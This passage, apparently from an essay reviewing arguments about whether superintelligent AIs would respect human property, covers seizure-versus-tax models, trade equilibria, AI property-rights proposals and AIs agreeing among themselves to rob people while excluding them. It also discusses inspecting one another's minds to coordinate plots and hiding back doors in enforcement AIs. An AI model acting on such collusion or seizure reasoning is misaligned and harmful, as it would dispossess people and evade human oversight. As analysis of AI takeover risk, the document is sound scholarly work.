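Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, people can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But the tax he describes also requires that the AI get more from people's work than it could get by using their resources itself.

Grace noted that a powerful agent would gain by taking someone's property if it could replace that person with something much more productive. Suppose the AI's own machines could get 40 tonnes a year from the mines, after costs, instead of the 25 it collects in tax. Seizing the mines would cost it 300 tonnes in damage and fighting. Its gain from seizure would then be

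50 − 300 + δ × 40/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, seizure is worth 110 tonnes and the tax 250. If δ is 0.98, seizure is worth 1,710 tonnes and the tax 1,250. Patience, which protected people in Thompson's model, now makes seizure more attractive, because a patient AI gives more weight to the extra 15 tonnes every year relative to the one-time loss.

Thompson answers in a footnote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, because a superintelligence's computing power would be better spent on problems that only it can solve. As with wages, comparative advantage protects people much less if the AI needs few resources to run another copy that does the work.

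Under secure property rights, an AI that could make better use of the mines would buy or rent them, and the owners could retire on the money. AIs would do the mining either way, so the law would only determine whether the owners got paid. Hanson's argument therefore covers a situation that Thompson's doesn't, in which the retired owners produce nothing the AIs need and their safety depends entirely on how the AIs treat one another.

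Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm were greater. But however much they wanted to pay, they would have to own something that the AI values more than the polluting activity and can't take from them.

### Could superintelligence be useless?

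In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a different pessimistic result, in which nobody steals but people and superintelligences don't trade at all. In their model, each agent spends fixed fractions of its money on its own products and on those of others. Money circulates, and each agent wants the highest long-run benefit per round, which depends on how much money the agent ends up holding and how much use it gets from each dollar it spends.

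Cai and colleagues prove a theorem about two powerful AIs and two people. They assume that every buyer gets more from a dollar spent on either AI's products than on either person's. An AI therefore never buys from people, because it does better by spending the money on its own products, and any money a person spends on AI products never comes back. Someone who spends 10% of their remaining money on AI products in every round has about 0.5% of it left after 50 rounds. In equilibrium, people therefore buy only from people, and the AIs contribute nothing to them.

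This result comes from assuming that a dollar always buys the same amount of benefit from each seller. In most markets, people who can't sell their products lower their prices. Suppose a dollar spent on an AI's own products gives it 10 units of benefit, and a dollar spent on a person's work gives it only 1. If the person cuts the price from $1 to $0.09, the AI gets about 11 units per dollar and should buy the person's work. Cai and colleagues rule out such price cuts by holding the benefit per dollar fixed, so their theorem doesn't contradict the usual case for comparative advantage.

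The assumption that agents spend fixed fractions of their money also matters. Cai and colleagues find that when there are only two agents, they trade only if each gets at least twice as much benefit from a dollar spent on the other's products as from one spent on its own. Suppose both spend everything on each other's products, so each holds half the money. If one switches to its own products while the other keeps buying from it, it eventually holds all the money, twice what it had while trading. In practice, a buyer whose money was running out would probably stop buying long before that.

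The model gives little reason to think that superintelligence would be useless, but lower prices wouldn't necessarily save people, because a seller who restores trade by cutting a price to $0.09 may not be able to live on $0.09. People could also stay as well off as before by trading only with each other, provided they kept their land and energy. The paper is about trade and doesn't address whether they would keep them. If the AIs had no use for anything people sold, they would lose no trade by taking those resources.

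### Leaving people out of the deal

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares question whether there would be many rival AIs. One might pull ahead of the rest, or several might build a joint successor. Hanson finds this unlikely. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that people would "do fine" if each AI venture were only a small part of the world, even if some ventures suffered coups. It objects that a superintelligence could build a highly productive economy of its own from scratch.

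Yudkowsky and Soares also think people would be in danger even if there were many AIs. The AIs could agree to respect one another's property but leave people out of the agreement. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen, you don't conclude that he will steal from you. Similarly, one AI could watch another rob people without fearing that it would be next.

This directly challenges the argument from precedent. When people own 10% of all wealth, robbing them is a bad deal for an AI only if it creates a risk above 10% that the AI will be robbed later. If AIs can inspect one another's minds and confirm that none of them plans further robberies, that risk could be close to zero. Inspection would also help plotters. If they could choose partners who each had only a 0.1% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of the 50 would report it would rise from 8% to 95%.

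Assadi doubts that AIs could trust one another this much. He points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI might not learn much from seeing another's software. Two AIs could build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Current language models lend his caution some support, since they still make mistakes about what short programs will do. But the AIs would only need to trust one another enough to judge the risk of being next smaller than the gain.

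The recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which some agents gave up their own runs to help others, suggest that AI agents can already act together to some extent. But they are very weak evidence about superintelligences. Today's AIs can't legally own property, so such incidents can't show whether AIs that did own property would refrain from taking people's for fear of losing their own next.

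Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who own most of the wealth to mice that legally own and govern a city full of humans. They can't say when the humans would take over, but they expect it to happen because the arrangement isn't in equilibrium. Against such comparisons, Barnett argues that people, unlike animals, can talk to AIs and make contracts with them. He also notes that most countries with almost no army aren't invaded. But a contract protects the weaker party only if someone enforces it. Barnett and Kulveit both think AIs could end up enforcing contracts, but they disagree about whether those AIs would have a reason to do so on people's behalf.

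### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law makes conflict between people and AIs more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they model the two sides as players in a prisoner's dilemma: whatever one side does, the other does best by permanently disempowering or destroying it. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small deals that benefit both, and either would lose future deals if it attacked.

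Repeated deals protect people only while they have something to sell, as in a society of selfish equals. Assadi also wants AIs to have property rights, but his argument doesn't depend on AIs wanting human labour. An AI with savings would have its own reason to fear insecure property rights. He adds that AI companies would have to build AIs that willingly pay back the cost of their training, which would give the companies a commercial reason to make AIs that share the companies' goals.

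Assadi and Grace warn against a clear dividing line between people and AIs. If everyone expects the next conflict to be between those two groups, plotters hardly need to recruit in secret, because each AI already expects the others to join. Taking from people would also set less of a precedent if no other group were so clearly separate. Grace therefore thought it would be dangerous to put AIs under different laws from people. A mixture of many kinds of AIs, people and combinations of the two would make it harder to tell who was on which side.

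History gives this approach only limited support. Assadi observes that the worst seizures have usually happened between societies with no shared legal system, as in Tasmania in the 19th century. But the Cherokees had treaties with the US government when it took their land. He argues that breaking those treaties hurt Americans, because other tribes then had less reason to trust their offers and the wars that followed were worse. Even if he is right, that harm didn't stop the government from taking the land.

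Assadi's proposal also depends on how quickly AIs become powerful. If they spend many years working in human companies and saving money in human banks, they will have a lot invested in the existing system. But if one becomes stronger than everyone else within a few months, it will not need that system. He puts the chance of a rapid software-driven takeoff at 5% to 10%.
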